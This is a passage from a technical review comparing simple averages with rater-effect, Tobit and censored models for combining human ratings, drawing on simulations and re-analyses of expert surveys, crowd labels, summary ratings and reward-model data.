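In some simulations every rater had a reliability of 1, and in others reliability varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1. When the standard deviation was 1, about 18% of raters had negative reliability, meaning they tended to give better items lower scores. Raters could also differ in how they used the scale. In some datasets each rater had a constant offset, and in others the thresholds varied separately. In a third kind, a rater's thresholds were mostly too high or mostly too low.

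Each offset had two parts, one shared by all the experts on a country and one specific to each expert. Each part had a standard deviation of 0.5 at the medium level and 1 at the high level, which gives the whole offset a standard deviation of about 0.7 and 1.4, respectively. If the noise is 20 points, as in the running example, these levels correspond to offsets of about 14 and 28 points. Even the medium level is above what Card and colleagues found in ratings of machine-generated text, where the offsets, when there were any, were about half the size of the noise.

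The study compared the simple mean with six item response theory (IRT) models, a family that includes the Rasch model and other threshold models. The table gives the mean squared error for the simple mean and two of these models. One model gives each rater an offset, the other gives each rater a set of thresholds, and both estimate each rater's reliability. Each figure is the median across three simulated datasets.

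| Differences in scale use | Reliability | Simple mean | Offset model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| None | Varies widely | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Thresholds, medium | Equal | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Thresholds, high | Equal | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Offsets, medium | Equal | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Offsets, medium | Varies widely | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
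| Offsets, high | Equal | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Offsets, high | Varies widely | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

When raters are alike, the mean is hard to beat. The simplest IRT model, which has no rater terms, has the same error (0.18), and the offset model has nearly twice as much. The offset model probably does worse because most experts on a country have scored few others, so it attributes part of the real difference between countries to their experts' severity, as in the earlier example of two unlinked groups.

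Large offsets reverse this result. The mean's error rises to 0.74, while the offset model's rises only to 0.42. Adding experts on the same country would not help the mean much, because half of the variance in their offsets is common to all of them. The same problem arises with the vendor whose severe raters handle all the German answers.

Widely varying reliability also doubles the mean's error, to 0.36, even when raters all use the scale in the same way, while the threshold model's error stays at 0.22. At the middle setting the errors are similar, at 0.25 and 0.23. The mean is therefore adequate for a moderate spread in reliability, but not for the wide spread, where a sixth of the raters score backwards. It seems unlikely that so many people would score chatbot answers backwards. Raj's fitted lines for 1,394 PRISM raters included only one negative slope, although shrinkage may have hidden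 a few others.

The threshold model's 0.91 shows the risk of choosing a rater model for its flexibility. Its thresholds can represent any offset, but with offsets this large, its prior pulled the thresholds too strongly towards the common values, and the model did worse than the mean.

### Error, ranking and coverage

Part of the models' advantage in squared error comes from shrinkage. Marquardt and Pemstein gave the simple means the same standard deviation as the true values, so if the two have correlation $r$, the mean squared error is $2(1-r)$. Multiplying the means by $r$ would lower it to $1-r^2$ without changing the ranking. With high offsets and equal reliability, $r$ is 0.63, so this step alone would cut the error from 0.74 to about 0.60, which is over two-fifths of the offset model's gain.

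For rankings, the study reports Kendall's rank correlation $k$. If there are no ties, a share $(1+k)/2$ of all pairs is in the right order. When raters are alike, the simple mean orders 87% of pairs correctly, the threshold model 84.5% and the offset model 81%. With high offsets and equal reliability, the mean orders 72.5% correctly, the threshold model 74.5% and the offset model 78.5%. In this second case, the threshold model ranks slightly better than the mean even though its squared error is worse.

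The simulations also measure coverage, which is how often a model's 95% intervals contain the true value. It should be about 95%. When raters are alike, coverage is 95% for the simplest IRT model and 90% for the threshold model. With high offsets and equal reliability, it is 89% for the offset model, 61% for the threshold model, and 48% for a model with reliability but no terms for scale use. When coverage is this low, a developer who gave more weight to items with narrow intervals would be trusting many wrong values.

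These simulations favour the IRT models in one respect. The medium offset condition uses exactly the standard deviations that the offset model assumes. The widest reliability condition uses the spread that the models assume, except that the models rule out negative values. Even so, the offset model was slightly worse than the mean at medium offsets with equal reliability, because linkage was thin.

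### A second study with less help for the models

In *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2021) removed some of this help. They simulated 1,445 experts and 26,120 country-years, again based on the political killings question, but experts on the same country no longer shared a tendency. They generated scores in two ways, one using personal thresholds and the other using Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, a political science model that gives each rater an offset, a slope and a noise level, much like the straight-line model of stretched scales. The true values followed either a bell-shaped distribution or one that was roughly even across the scale.

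The simulations compared the simple mean, the bootstrapped mean and median, Aldrich-McKelvey scaling and IRT models. Bootstrapping draws many samples, with replacement, from an item's own ratings and uses the spread of their means or medians to measure uncertainty. The Aldrich-McKelvey and IRT models were each tested with and without hierarchical clustering, which pulls a rater's parameters towards those of other raters, especially those who mainly score the same country.

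The simulated raters varied in both scale use and reliability, at either a low or a high level. Marquardt and Pemstein call the low level perhaps optimistic. At the high level, differences in scale use often spanned the whole range of true values, far more than a 10-point offset on a slider.

At the low level with bell-shaped true values, the simple mean, the bootstrapped mean and the hierarchical models had similar errors, whichever process generated the scores. The hierarchical models had better coverage than the bootstrapped mean. One probable reason is that bootstrapping uses only an item's own few ratings. If five experts all give a country a 4, every resample also averages 4 and the interval has no width, even though the true value remains uncertain.

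At the high level, the hierarchical models had the lowest errors and the best coverage, and Aldrich-McKelvey scaling and IRT performed almost equally well. The bootstrapped median did worse than the mean at both levels, except that it did slightly better when the true values were spread evenly, the raters differed little and Aldrich-McKelvey scaling had generated the scores. When the true values were spread evenly, the hierarchical IRT intervals had better coverage than the Aldrich-McKelvey ones.

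The rater models without hierarchical clustering never beat the clustered versions, and they had larger errors at the low level. Like Fisher's method with only five answers per rater, they have difficulty because they must estimate several parameters for each person from sparse data. Marquardt and Pemstein expect the choice of method to matter less with more than five experts per item. They recommend hierarchical models throughout, but the results support the mean equally well for a developer who only needs point estimates from fairly similar raters.

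### One rating or two

The experts' offsets were hard to estimate because few shared items linked the experts. *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) simulated an easier case, in which 36 raters score written answers on a school test and the analyst estimates each student's ability. The simulation assigned raters at random and gave ability a standard deviation of 1.

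In the milder conditions, about 20% of raters were clearly lenient or severe, by 0.5 to 0.75 points on a three-point scale or 0.5 to 1.25 points on a five-point scale. In the harsher conditions, the share rose to 25%. The other raters still had offsets of up to half a point. Separately, 5% or 25% of raters were inconsistent.

The first study fitted a standard IRT model that ignores raters. With one rating per answer, rater effects increased the typical error of the model's maximum likelihood estimates from about 0.48 to 0.79, averaged over all conditions. Summing two ratings, which is equivalent to taking their mean, reduced the error to about 0.66. Estimates that use shrinkage had errors of about 0.40 without rater effects, 0.54 with one rating and 0.49 with two. Rater effects barely changed the average bias, as one would expect when answers are assigned to raters at random.

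Asking more questions helped more than adding a second rating, though both double the number of ratings. Going from five to ten answers per student reduced the error by 25% to 37% when rater effects were present, compared with 10% to 17% for the second rating. For a developer comparing whole language models, this supports rating more answers from each model before rating any answer twice. It doesn't show how to get the best training target for a single answer.

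The second study kept two ratings per answer and compared the standard model with the hierarchical rater model of Patz and colleagues, which estimates an offset and a noise level for each rater. It simulated 1,000 students with ten answers each and used the milder level of rater effects. Song and colleagues found that the rater model was consistently more accurate.

However, these simulations favored the hierarchical rater model, because it had generated the ratings. The 36 raters also gave about 556 of the 20,000 ratings each, roughly twelve times as many as a PRISM participant gave, which made the offsets easy to estimate.

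### Personal scales

Raban applied the estimator for personal scales to real ratings, where the true quality is unknown, but its error can be calculated in the simple example given earlier. Stretching the averages from a standard deviation of 15 to 25 leaves a typical error of 10 points, however many people rate each item. The estimator should do better when raters use the scale in very different ways but make little random error, because the stretching then does less harm.

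### Recovering clipped scores

Teshima and colleagues tested their methods for censored data on randomly generated tables of raters and items, clipping entries that passed a limit. The methods recovered the original tables from the clipped entries and handled clipping better than ordinary matrix completion, which fills in a table by assuming that a few common patterns explain its rows.

Their small example shows how the mechanism works. Five raters score five items, scores are capped at 10, and one score is missing. The fifth rater's scores are 8, 10, 6, 9 and 4, and the 10 is clipped. On the last three items, where nothing is clipped or missing, this rater's scores equal the sum of the first and third raters' scores (4+2, 7+2 and 4+0). Those two raters gave the clipped item 7 and 6, so the hidden score must be 13, which matches the true value.

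In this example, a simple mean ranks all five items correctly but understates the gap between the top two. Clipping lowers the best item's average from 9.8 to 7.6 and the second-best item's from 7.0 to 6.4, so the gap shrinks from 2.8 to 1.2. The censored method improves on the mean here only by recovering the size of the differences.

The method depends entirely on such shared patterns. Using its loss to fit one number to an item with ratings of 55, 70 and 100 gives 75, the simple mean, because the loss treats the 100 as an ordinary rating for any prediction below it. The result is the simple mean for any item unless all of its ratings are at the limit. Only other information, from raters' habits or the text of an answer, can raise a prediction above 100.

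Real ratings are also much noisier than this example. With noise of 20 points, no rater's scores are exactly the sum of two others'. The theorem that guarantees exact recovery assumes no noise and many observations. For a table of 1,000 raters and 1,000 items with the simplest pattern, its bound is several hundred ratings per item, before multiplying by constants. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery from three ratings per item.

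### Tobit estimates with few ratings or skewed opinions

Even when opinions follow a bell curve, the Tobit model needs a fair number of ratings to be more accurate than the simple mean. For an answer with a latent quality of 90 and noise of 20, the mean of three ratings is 4 points too low on average, but its root-mean-square error, which includes that bias, is only 9.5 points. The large-sample formula for the Tobit estimate, with the noise level known, gives an error of 12.1 points. Tobit overtakes the mean at about 14 ratings.

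The mean does better with few ratings because the rating limit of 100 reduces its random error. As with shrinkage, a smaller error does not necessarily mean a better ranking. For an answer of quality 105, the crossover comes at only four ratings according to the formula, but about one set of four in eight consists entirely of 100s and has no finite Tobit estimate.

Skewed opinions cause errors that more ratings cannot remove. In the next table, the latent quality is always 90 and the standard deviation is always 20, but the shape of the distribution varies. The skewed distributions are exponential. The Tobit model uses the correct standard deviation, and the number of ratings is unlimited.

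| Opinions around a latent quality of 90 | Simple mean | Tobit estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Long tail of low opinions | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| Long tail of high opinions | 85.5 | 88.3 |

When opinions have a long tail of low values, the Tobit estimate is 3.3 points too high and the mean is only 2.1 points too low. This shape is plausible for very good answers, which most people like and a few strongly dislike. When the tail is of high values, the Tobit estimate is closer to the true quality than the mean is.

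The skew can also make the Tobit model rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a second answer has a latent quality of 93 and a long tail of high opinions. Its Tobit estimate is 91.2, about two points below the estimate for the answer with quality 90 and a tail of low opinions. The simple means of the two answers are almost equal, so neither method identifies the better one.

One possible remedy is the flexible mixture in O'Neill's Tobit regression trees, which predict a censored outcome from many features. A reward model could in principle use such a mixture because it pools thousands of items. The other risk would remain, because the top of the scale may be a real maximum, as it is in the health-score simulation by Pullenayegum and colleagues.

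### Which conditions have simulations covered?

The last column of the table below shows the method with the lowest error. "Calculation" marks the two results for an answer of quality 90 with bell-shaped opinions. For the first study of political experts, the share of ratings at a limit comes from the study's baseline thresholds, which put about 55% of scores in the top or bottom category if the true values are bell-shaped.

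| Source | Ratings per item | Spread between raters | Ratings at a limit | Design | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017 | Usually 5 or more | None | Over half | Unbalanced, thin linkage | Simple mean, tied with simplest IRT model |
| Same | Same | Offsets 0.7 times the noise | Over half | Same | Threshold model, narrowly |
| Same | Same | Offsets 1.4 times the noise | Over half | Same | Offset model |
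| Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021 | Few | Low | Not varied separately | Unbalanced, thin linkage | Mean and hierarchical models similar |
| Same | Few | High | Not varied separately | Same | Hierarchical models |
| Song and colleagues | 2 | Mostly within half a point | Not varied separately | Random assignment, 36 raters | Rater model |
| Teshima and colleagues | Random part of a table | A few shared patterns | Some, at the top | Incomplete | Censored matrix completion; simple mean not compared |
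| Calculation | 3 | None | 31% | Any | Simple mean |
| Calculation | 14 or more | None | 31% | Any | Tobit |
| **No simulation** | 3 | Moderate offsets | Few | Balanced | Theory predicts the same ranking |
| **No simulation** | 3 | Moderate offsets | 10% to 40% | Balanced or not | Unknown |

The case in the last row matters most for slider ratings of chatbot answers, but none of these simulations tests the combined censoring and random-effects model on it. The threshold models for political experts come closest, because they allow for differences between raters and treat the top category as open-ended. But a five-point scale can give different opinions the same rating anywhere on the scale, while a slider does so only at its ends. Clipped matrix completion also allows for both censoring and rater differences, since its patterns can include severe and lenient raters, but it was compared with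 another method of filling in tables.

A direct test would take little effort. A researcher could copy the rating pattern of a real slider dataset, give the raters offsets of 0, 10 and 20 points, and raise the latent qualities until 10%, 20% and 40% of ratings are at 100. Comparing the pair accuracy of the simple mean, Tobit, random offsets and the combined model would fill the gap, provided that some simulated opinions were skewed and some simulated raters who gave 100 really meant "perfect".

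## Re-analyses of real human ratings

A researcher who re-analyses real ratings does not have the known true values of a simulation, and so needs another way to tell whether a new method has helped. Some datasets include gold answers, usually from experts, for at least some items. Where there are none, the researcher can test how well the method predicts held-out ratings. Other re-analyses use neither check and only report that scores or ranks changed after fitting a model, which shows that the choice of method matters but not which method is right.

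Gold answers exist only for questions with a definite answer, such as whether two product descriptions refer to the same product. The studies below that check their results against gold answers therefore use categorical labels, and their findings apply only indirectly to slider ratings.

### Majority votes against gold answers

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, tested majority voting, nine existing models and one of their own on 19 crowdsourced datasets. The raters' tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets, the breed of dogs and the relevance of search results. The datasets averaged from 3 to 39 labels per item, and 16 of them averaged at least 5.

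Ten of the 19 datasets have only two categories. There, majority voting is the simple mean with a cut-off: count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and answer yes if the mean is above 0.5. The model that Li and colleagues propose, Bayesian Weighted Average, replaces this simple mean with a weighted one. In the form they tested, the estimate for item $i$ and the weight of rater $j$ are

$$t_i=\frac{\mu+\sum_j w_j\,y_{ij}}{1+\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{a+N_j}{b+\sum_i (t_i-y_{ij})^2}.$$

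Here $\mu$ is the average estimate over all items, and $N_j$ is the number of items that rater $j$ labelled. The sum in the second denominator is rater $j$'s total squared disagreement with the current estimates. The constants $a$ and $b$ treat every rater as if they had already labelled $a$ items and got $b$ of them wrong. The algorithm starts from the simple means, computes the weights, uses them to recompute the estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

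With $a=30$ and $b=6$, a rater who has labelled 70 items gets a weight of 7.7 if the total disagreement is 7, and 3.7 if it is 21. A rater who has labelled only four items gets a weight between 3.4 and 5.7, whatever the disagreement on those four. This shrinkage of the reliability estimates matters in practice, as accuracy rose steeply when Li and colleagues increased $a$ from zero to about ten, then levelled off.

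If all raters have the same weight, the formula pulls the simple mean towards $\mu$, just as the random-effects model does for items. So the comparison with majority voting measures how much it helps to let raters differ in how noisy they are. It doesn't test offsets, because the model has none.

On average, majority voting was right 81.96% of the time and the new model, with its better setting, was right 83.52% of the time, or about one-twelfth fewer errors. One of the nine older models, a Bayesian model called iBCC, also reached 83.52%.

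In Li and colleagues' table of results, seven of the nine older models had a higher average accuracy than majority voting, and two had a lower one (81.41% and 80.54%). These results don't support the abstract's claim that most such models do worse than majority voting when items have many labels. The table does support the weaker claim that few of the gains are reliable. In one-sided tests across the datasets, only one older model beat majority voting at the 0.05 level. The new model did so in both of its settings (p = 0.019 and 0.021).

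Even these p-values seem to overstate the evidence. Li and colleagues ran eleven such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a signed-rank test treats all 19 datasets as independent, although some overlap. One combines the labels of two others, one is a small part of the largest, and two contain the same items as other datasets with new labels.

The gains are small partly because extra labels already provide much of the benefit of a rater model. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and all the others 70%. With three raters, a majority vote is right 86.8% of the time. The best weighting, if the reliabilities are known, is to use the best rater's answer, which is right 90.0% of the time. With nine raters, the figures are 92.8% for a majority vote and 94.5% for the best weighting, so the advantage is roughly half as large. Having to estimate the weights could reduce it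 further.

Li and colleagues say that existing models beat simple baselines when there are three labels or fewer per item, or when many raters are careless or hostile. A developer with three ratings per answer meets the first condition, so majority voting's decent results with five or more labels are weak support for averaging three slider positions.

Some of the more detailed rater models give each rater a full table of probabilities, one for each combination of true and chosen category. These models did well on three datasets where raters behaved very differently from one category to another, but less well where each rater had too few labels to estimate the table or where some categories were rare. Marquardt and Pemstein's simulations showed a similar risk with flexible rater thresholds.

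Li and colleagues' experience supports the doubt about those simulations. Their weights cannot be negative, so their model cannot represent a rater who reliably gives the wrong answer. They consider this a minor limitation because such raters are rare in practice and platforms mostly filter them out based on past performance.

Some of the 19 datasets have ordered categories, such as age ratings for websites on a four-step scale. Accuracy ignores the order, so a miss by one step counts as much as a miss by three. An average would normally do well on this kind of error, but the study unfortunately did not include one for these datasets, which are the closest in the collection to chatbot ratings.

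### Predicting hidden labels

Gold answers are imperfect because experts also disagree. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* and add a second check. They split each rater's labels into five parts, hid one part at a time, fitted each model to the rest and measured how much probability the model gave to the hidden labels.

One re-analysis compared six models on four language datasets. One model assumes that all raters are alike, two estimate each rater separately, and three use random effects for raters, items or both. It concluded that models with rater terms generally do better than those without, but that models that estimate each rater separately can overfit.

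One of the four datasets, from Phrase Detectives, shows why overfitting is a danger. Phrase Detectives is an online game in which players mark what the phrases in a text refer to. Players labelled 147 items on average, and the busiest labelled 3,395, but half labelled 13 or fewer. Error rates estimated separately for someone with 13 labels are mostly guesswork, as is a free offset in Fisher's method for a rater with few answers. The game also drew more spammers than a paid task would, and a rater model has fewer bad raters to detect when a developer screens raters.

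As with held-out slider ratings, a model can score well on hidden labels partly by learning raters' habits, such as always picking the same category. Learning these habits is of no use to a reward model.

### How far raters really differ

Researchers seldom report how much of the variance in real ratings is between items, between raters, and residual. *Subjective Assessments of Legibility in Ancient Manuscript Images* (Brenner and Sablatnig, 2021) reports all three. Twenty experts looked at 250 images of old manuscripts, drew boxes around any text they could see, and rated on a five-step scale how much of it they could read. Areas outside the boxes counted as 0. Brenner and Sablatnig then cut the images into patches of 2 by 2 millimetres and treated each patch as an item, leaving out those that most experts had marked as background.

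The variance was 2.133 between patches and 0.136 between experts, with a residual variance of 0.803. The experts' offsets account for only 4% of the total, which Brenner and Sablatnig take as a sign that legibility is a property of the image and not a matter of taste.

That reading is fair, but whether to correct the average depends on the size of the offsets relative to the noise. The offsets have a standard deviation of 0.37 and the noise has one of 0.90, a ratio of 0.41, which is a little below the 0.5 in the running example.

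The table compares this ratio with those for Card and colleagues' ratings of machine-written text and for the political experts that Marquardt and Pemstein simulated in 2017. The last column shows how much the error of a simple mean increases when each item has its own raters, whose offsets are independent.

| Ratings | Offsets ÷ noise | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text, three datasets | about 0 | about 0% |
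| Manuscript legibility | 0.41 | 8% |
| Running example | 0.5 | 12% |
| Machine-written text, three other datasets | 0.5 to 0.6 | 11% to 16% |
| Simulated experts, medium offsets | 0.7 | 22% |
| Simulated experts, high offsets | 1.4 | 73% |

All the measured ratios are below the simulation's medium level. At that level, the simple mean was about as accurate as the rater models if raters were equally reliable. So far, the measurements give little reason to expect the large gains that the offset model showed with high offsets, but seven datasets are a small sample, and none consists of slider ratings of chatbot answers.

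For the manuscripts, adding a fourth expert would help slightly more than correcting perfectly for the experts' offsets. The mean of three experts' scores has an intraclass correlation of 0.87, which a perfect correction would raise to 0.89 and a fourth expert would raise to 0.90. The correction would also hardly affect the ranking of patches, because the experts completed 4,718 of the 5,000 possible assessments, which makes the design almost balanced.

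Experts' inconsistency with themselves does not fully explain the remaining variance of 0.803. Each expert unknowingly scored a few images twice, and the two scores for a patch differed by 0.469 on average. If differences between experts follow a normal distribution, the variances imply that two experts' scores for the same patch differ by about 1.1 on average. The two figures cover slightly different sets of patches, but they are far apart. Much of the noise in the model seems to be lasting disagreement about particular patches, which a single offset per expert cannot remove.

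Some of this disagreement comes from where people drew the boxes. Scores varied more in the narrow strips where similar boxes did not overlap, with an average standard deviation of 1.22 compared with 0.75 elsewhere. Neighbouring patches also share a box, so the thousands of patches represent far fewer independent judgements, and the three variances are too uncertain to justify three decimal places.

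Brenner and Sablatnig also found a small link between raters' scores and the content of the items, a kind of link that can mislead a reward model. Experts scored text higher the better they knew its language, by 0.05 points for each of three steps in skill. That is at most 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5, which would do little harm here. The equivalent effect may be larger in chatbot ratings, where raters may write their own prompts.

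Brenner and Sablatnig borrowed their method from image-quality research, which has a simple alternative to modelling raters. Researchers use a standard International Telecommunication Union procedure to screen out people whose scores look abnormal, then average the rest. The procedure rejected none of Brenner and Sablatnig's 20 experts, so the published legibility maps are simple means.

### Rasch scores for OpenAI's summaries

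People disagree more about text quality than about legibility. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, re-analysed ratings that OpenAI released from an early project on training summarisers with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings cover 19 sources of summaries. Most are language models trained in different ways, but they also include human writers and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

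Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement between raters on the 371 summaries that at least two people had scored. They used quadratic weighted kappa, which gives larger disagreements more weight and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy.

This form of kappa behaves much like the intraclass correlation of a single rating, which was 0.668 for the manuscripts. If the two are treated as equivalent, it takes two raters to judge a summary's accuracy as reliably as one expert judges a manuscript's legibility, and four or five to judge a summary's coherence that reliably. The kappa for coherence, 0.31, coincidentally equals the intraclass correlation in the running example.

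Agreement is low here partly because many of the scores are bunched at one point on the scale, and the same would be true for coherence in HelpSteer2. Most raters gave many 7s, especially for coherence and accuracy, and two raters chose exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. Raters 4, 10 and 12 did not follow this pattern, and the Rasch model classed the same three as severe.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then ranked the 19 sources in three ways. When they used simple averages, the top trained model was T5, which was trained on human-written summaries of such articles. Another model trained on the same kind of summaries came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. When they used a Rasch-type model without rater terms, the human-feedback model rose to second. When they included terms for each rater's severity and thresholds, two human-feedback models ranked above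 all the other sources, including the human writers.

The re-analyses conclude that simple means misrepresent how the models compare, because some models had lenient raters and others had harsh ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, as the theory of rater offsets makes fairly clear.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model to each of the 19 sources. Each fit needs its own convention to set its zero and, as with unlinked groups of raters, nothing in the data puts the results on a common scale. They also tried a single model that included the source as a term, which would have provided a common scale, but they could not estimate it.

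Suppose two sources write equally good summaries, with a quality of 1 on the Rasch scale, but one source's raters have an average severity of 0.5 and the other's have an average of −0.5. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, the sources score 0.5 and 1.5. The gap comes entirely from the raters' severity, as it would with simple means. If each fit sets the average quality to zero instead, all the sources tie. Fixing each rater's severity at the same value in all 19 fits would put the sources on the same scale, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't describe doing this. In their results, one rater's estimated severity varies a good deal from source to source. This could be because the zero point differs between fits, the samples are small, or the rater really likes one model's style.

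Rater severity should also have had little effect on comparisons between the simple means, because most raters scored the summaries from all 19 sources for each article they took on. Within such a set, a rater's severity affects all sources equally and cancels out when they are compared. Gaps in the data may have given some sources harsher raters, but a claim that leniency made certain models look strong needs figures on those gaps.

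The crowding of scores at 7 could also explain the new ranking. A Rasch model stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 6 to 7 may count for far more than the step from 4 to 5. If scores of 4, 6 and 7 correspond to Rasch qualities of 0, 1.5 and 4, a source whose summaries get 4 half the time and 7 the other half has a mean score of 5.5 and a mean quality of 2.0. A source that always gets 6 has a higher mean score but a mean quality of only 1.5. The order reverses even when raters don't differ, which may be why the model without rater terms already changed some ranks. Summaries with top marks on all four questions have no finite best estimate of quality, so the average of a source with many of them also depends on the value the software assigns them.

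A simpler analysis would remove severity without a scale problem. It would subtract each rater's average score over the 19 summaries of an article from that rater's score for each summary, then average the differences for each source. If the human-feedback models still rose to the top, severity would not be the reason. To find out which ranking is better, one could hide some raters' scores and predict them, or ask new people to choose between summaries from two sources whose order changed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept, and it is useful for finding raters who need attention. For example, it clearly picks out Rater 10, who was severe and kept to the middle of the scale.

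### A Tobit refit of attitude ratings

The most direct re-analysis for censoring comes from a study of persuasion. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets people write a story with a language model about their own lives after a policy failure. A control group used the same tool to write about something unrelated. Compared with this group, writing about the policy failure moved attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations in an experiment on cuts to science funding, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.67 in an experiment on a cyberattack on satellites.

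Ashkinaze and colleagues wondered whether the first effect was small because participants already supported science funding so strongly that their ratings could not go any higher. They refitted every attitude question with a two-sided Tobit model. The next table gives the share of each group at the top of the scale and the least-squares and Tobit estimates of the effect, in standard deviations. The "Rescaled" column divides the least-squares estimate by the average share of people below the top, which applies Greene's rule in reverse.

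| Question | At the top, control → story | Least squares | Rescaled | Tobit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research's share of spending | 0.3% → 0.6% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Science benefits people like me | 27.4% → 27.6% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Satellites: personal importance | 13.7% → 24.8% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Satellites: importance vs other issues | 6.5% → 14.8% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
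| Satellites: spend to reduce risk | 3.8% → 10.7% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Satellites: spending priority | 2.7% → 12.8% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Satellites: take action | 5.8% → 15.8% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Satellites: support a bill | 8.5% → 19.1% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Satellites: oppose cuts | 5.8% → 16.8% | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The first two rows show that a ceiling doesn't explain the weak result for science funding. In the first row, under 1% of people are at the top of the scale, and the estimate barely changes. The small rise may even come from the bottom of the scale, since the average answer was below 20 out of 100. In the second row, over a quarter of people are at the top, but the share is the same in both groups, and the effect stays at 0.02. In the satellite experiment, where the story pushed more people to the top of the slider, every estimate rose by 8% to 16%.

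Greene's rule predicts the Tobit estimate to within 0.01 in eight of the nine rows, even though it assumes normally distributed predictors and the predictor here is group membership. An analyst can therefore approximate the size of a Tobit correction by counting the ratings at the limit, without fitting the model. If 10% of ratings are at the top of the scale, effects should grow by about a tenth.

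The larger estimates are no more certain. For personal importance, the 95% interval widens from 0.31 to 0.36 as the estimate rises from 0.62 to 0.72, so the effect is as many standard errors from zero as before. For the question on whether science benefits people, the estimate doesn't change but the interval becomes 40% wider. The seven satellite questions rank in the same order by effect size under both methods, except that the two smallest effects swap places. Those two differ by 0.01 under least squares and 0.02 under Tobit.

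The one row where the rule fails shows unequal spread in real slider data. The story raised the average for personal importance from 68.6 to 83.1 and narrowed the standard deviation from 25.4 to 18.9. The Tobit model assumes the same spread in both groups. If each group instead has its own bell curve, chosen to match its average and its share of ratings at 100, the latent averages are about 70.5 and 86.1. The difference is 0.67 standard deviations, roughly halfway between the least-squares estimate and the Tobit estimate. By this rough calculation, half of the Tobit correction came from assuming a common spread.

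Each participant answered once about their own opinion, so the study doesn't combine several raters' scores for one item. For a developer, the nearest equivalent would be comparing two language models, each with many rated answers. Based on these figures, a Tobit model would widen the gap between the language models' scores by a predictable amount and seldom change which one scores higher.

The refit also doesn't show that people who chose 100 held stronger opinions than the slider could record. Testing that would require another measure that could distinguish among them, such as how much of a small payment they would give to the cause. If people who chose 100 gave more in the story group than in the control group, the slider would have missed a real difference.

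## Experiments that train or adjust reward models

A limited search of the literature found no direct test of simple averages against censored random-effects models for training reward models. Such a test would train two otherwise identical reward models on the same human ratings, one using the mean of each answer's ratings and the other using estimates from a censored random-effects model. New raters would then choose between pairs of answers, and the better reward model would be the one whose scores matched their choices more often.

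Several experiments test part of the question. Raj adjusted a finished reward model to each rater's habits. Wang and colleagues changed which judgements went into an average. In *ReasonEdit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned ratings into percentiles before averaging them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual loss with one designed for ordered categories.

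### What a direct test needs

Data are one obstacle to a direct test, which needs several ratings per answer, a fine-grained scale and a stable identifier for each rater. PRISM has a slider and identifiers, but its raters seldom scored the same answer. HelpSteer2 has at least three ratings per answer, but Raj notes that the public release does not identify the raters.

PluriHarms, another dataset that Raj uses, comes closer. It contains 15,000 ratings of harm on a scale from 0 to 100, from 100 people and for 150 prompts, so apparently each person rated every prompt. That is too few prompts to train a reward model but enough to compare training targets. A researcher could draw three ratings per prompt at random, combine them in different ways and see which result is closest to the average of the other 97. If the ratings have noise of 20 points, that average has a standard error of about 2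 points. However, it is an average of expressed scores, so a censored model's estimates would have to be converted back to the slider scale for a fair comparison.

How well a trained reward model scores also depends on how the ratings it is tested against are combined. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) judges three existing reward models against the simple mean of three expert and five crowd ratings of each summary. A reward model trained on simple means would have an advantage on such a test. The simple mean also may not be the best way to combine these eight ratings. If crowd ratings have twice the standard deviation of expert ratings, the mean of all eight has a standard error about 4% larger than the mean of the three expert ratings alone, while weighting each rating by its precision gives a standard error 16% smaller than that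 of the expert mean. Here a developer would gain more from knowing which group a rater belongs to than from estimating eight separate offsets.

### Adjusting a finished reward model to each rater

PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj first trained an ordinary reward model on 21,474 PRISM pairs from 1,113 people. The model picked the preferred answer in 64.0% of pairs from people outside the training data. Raj then fitted the straight lines described earlier for the 1,394 raters with at least six slider ratings.

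In a test that hid a fifth of the ratings at a time, the typical error was 25.52 points for the shared line, 23.73 for separate lines without shrinkage, and 23.33 for PEBS. Shrinkage helps only slightly on average but matters for raters with few ratings. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per rater to match the shared line, while PEBS was worse than the shared line with about three ratings but better from five onwards.

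Most of the improvement comes from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting the slopes alone and 8.58% for correcting both. The gain from the offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so it requires no information about answer quality.

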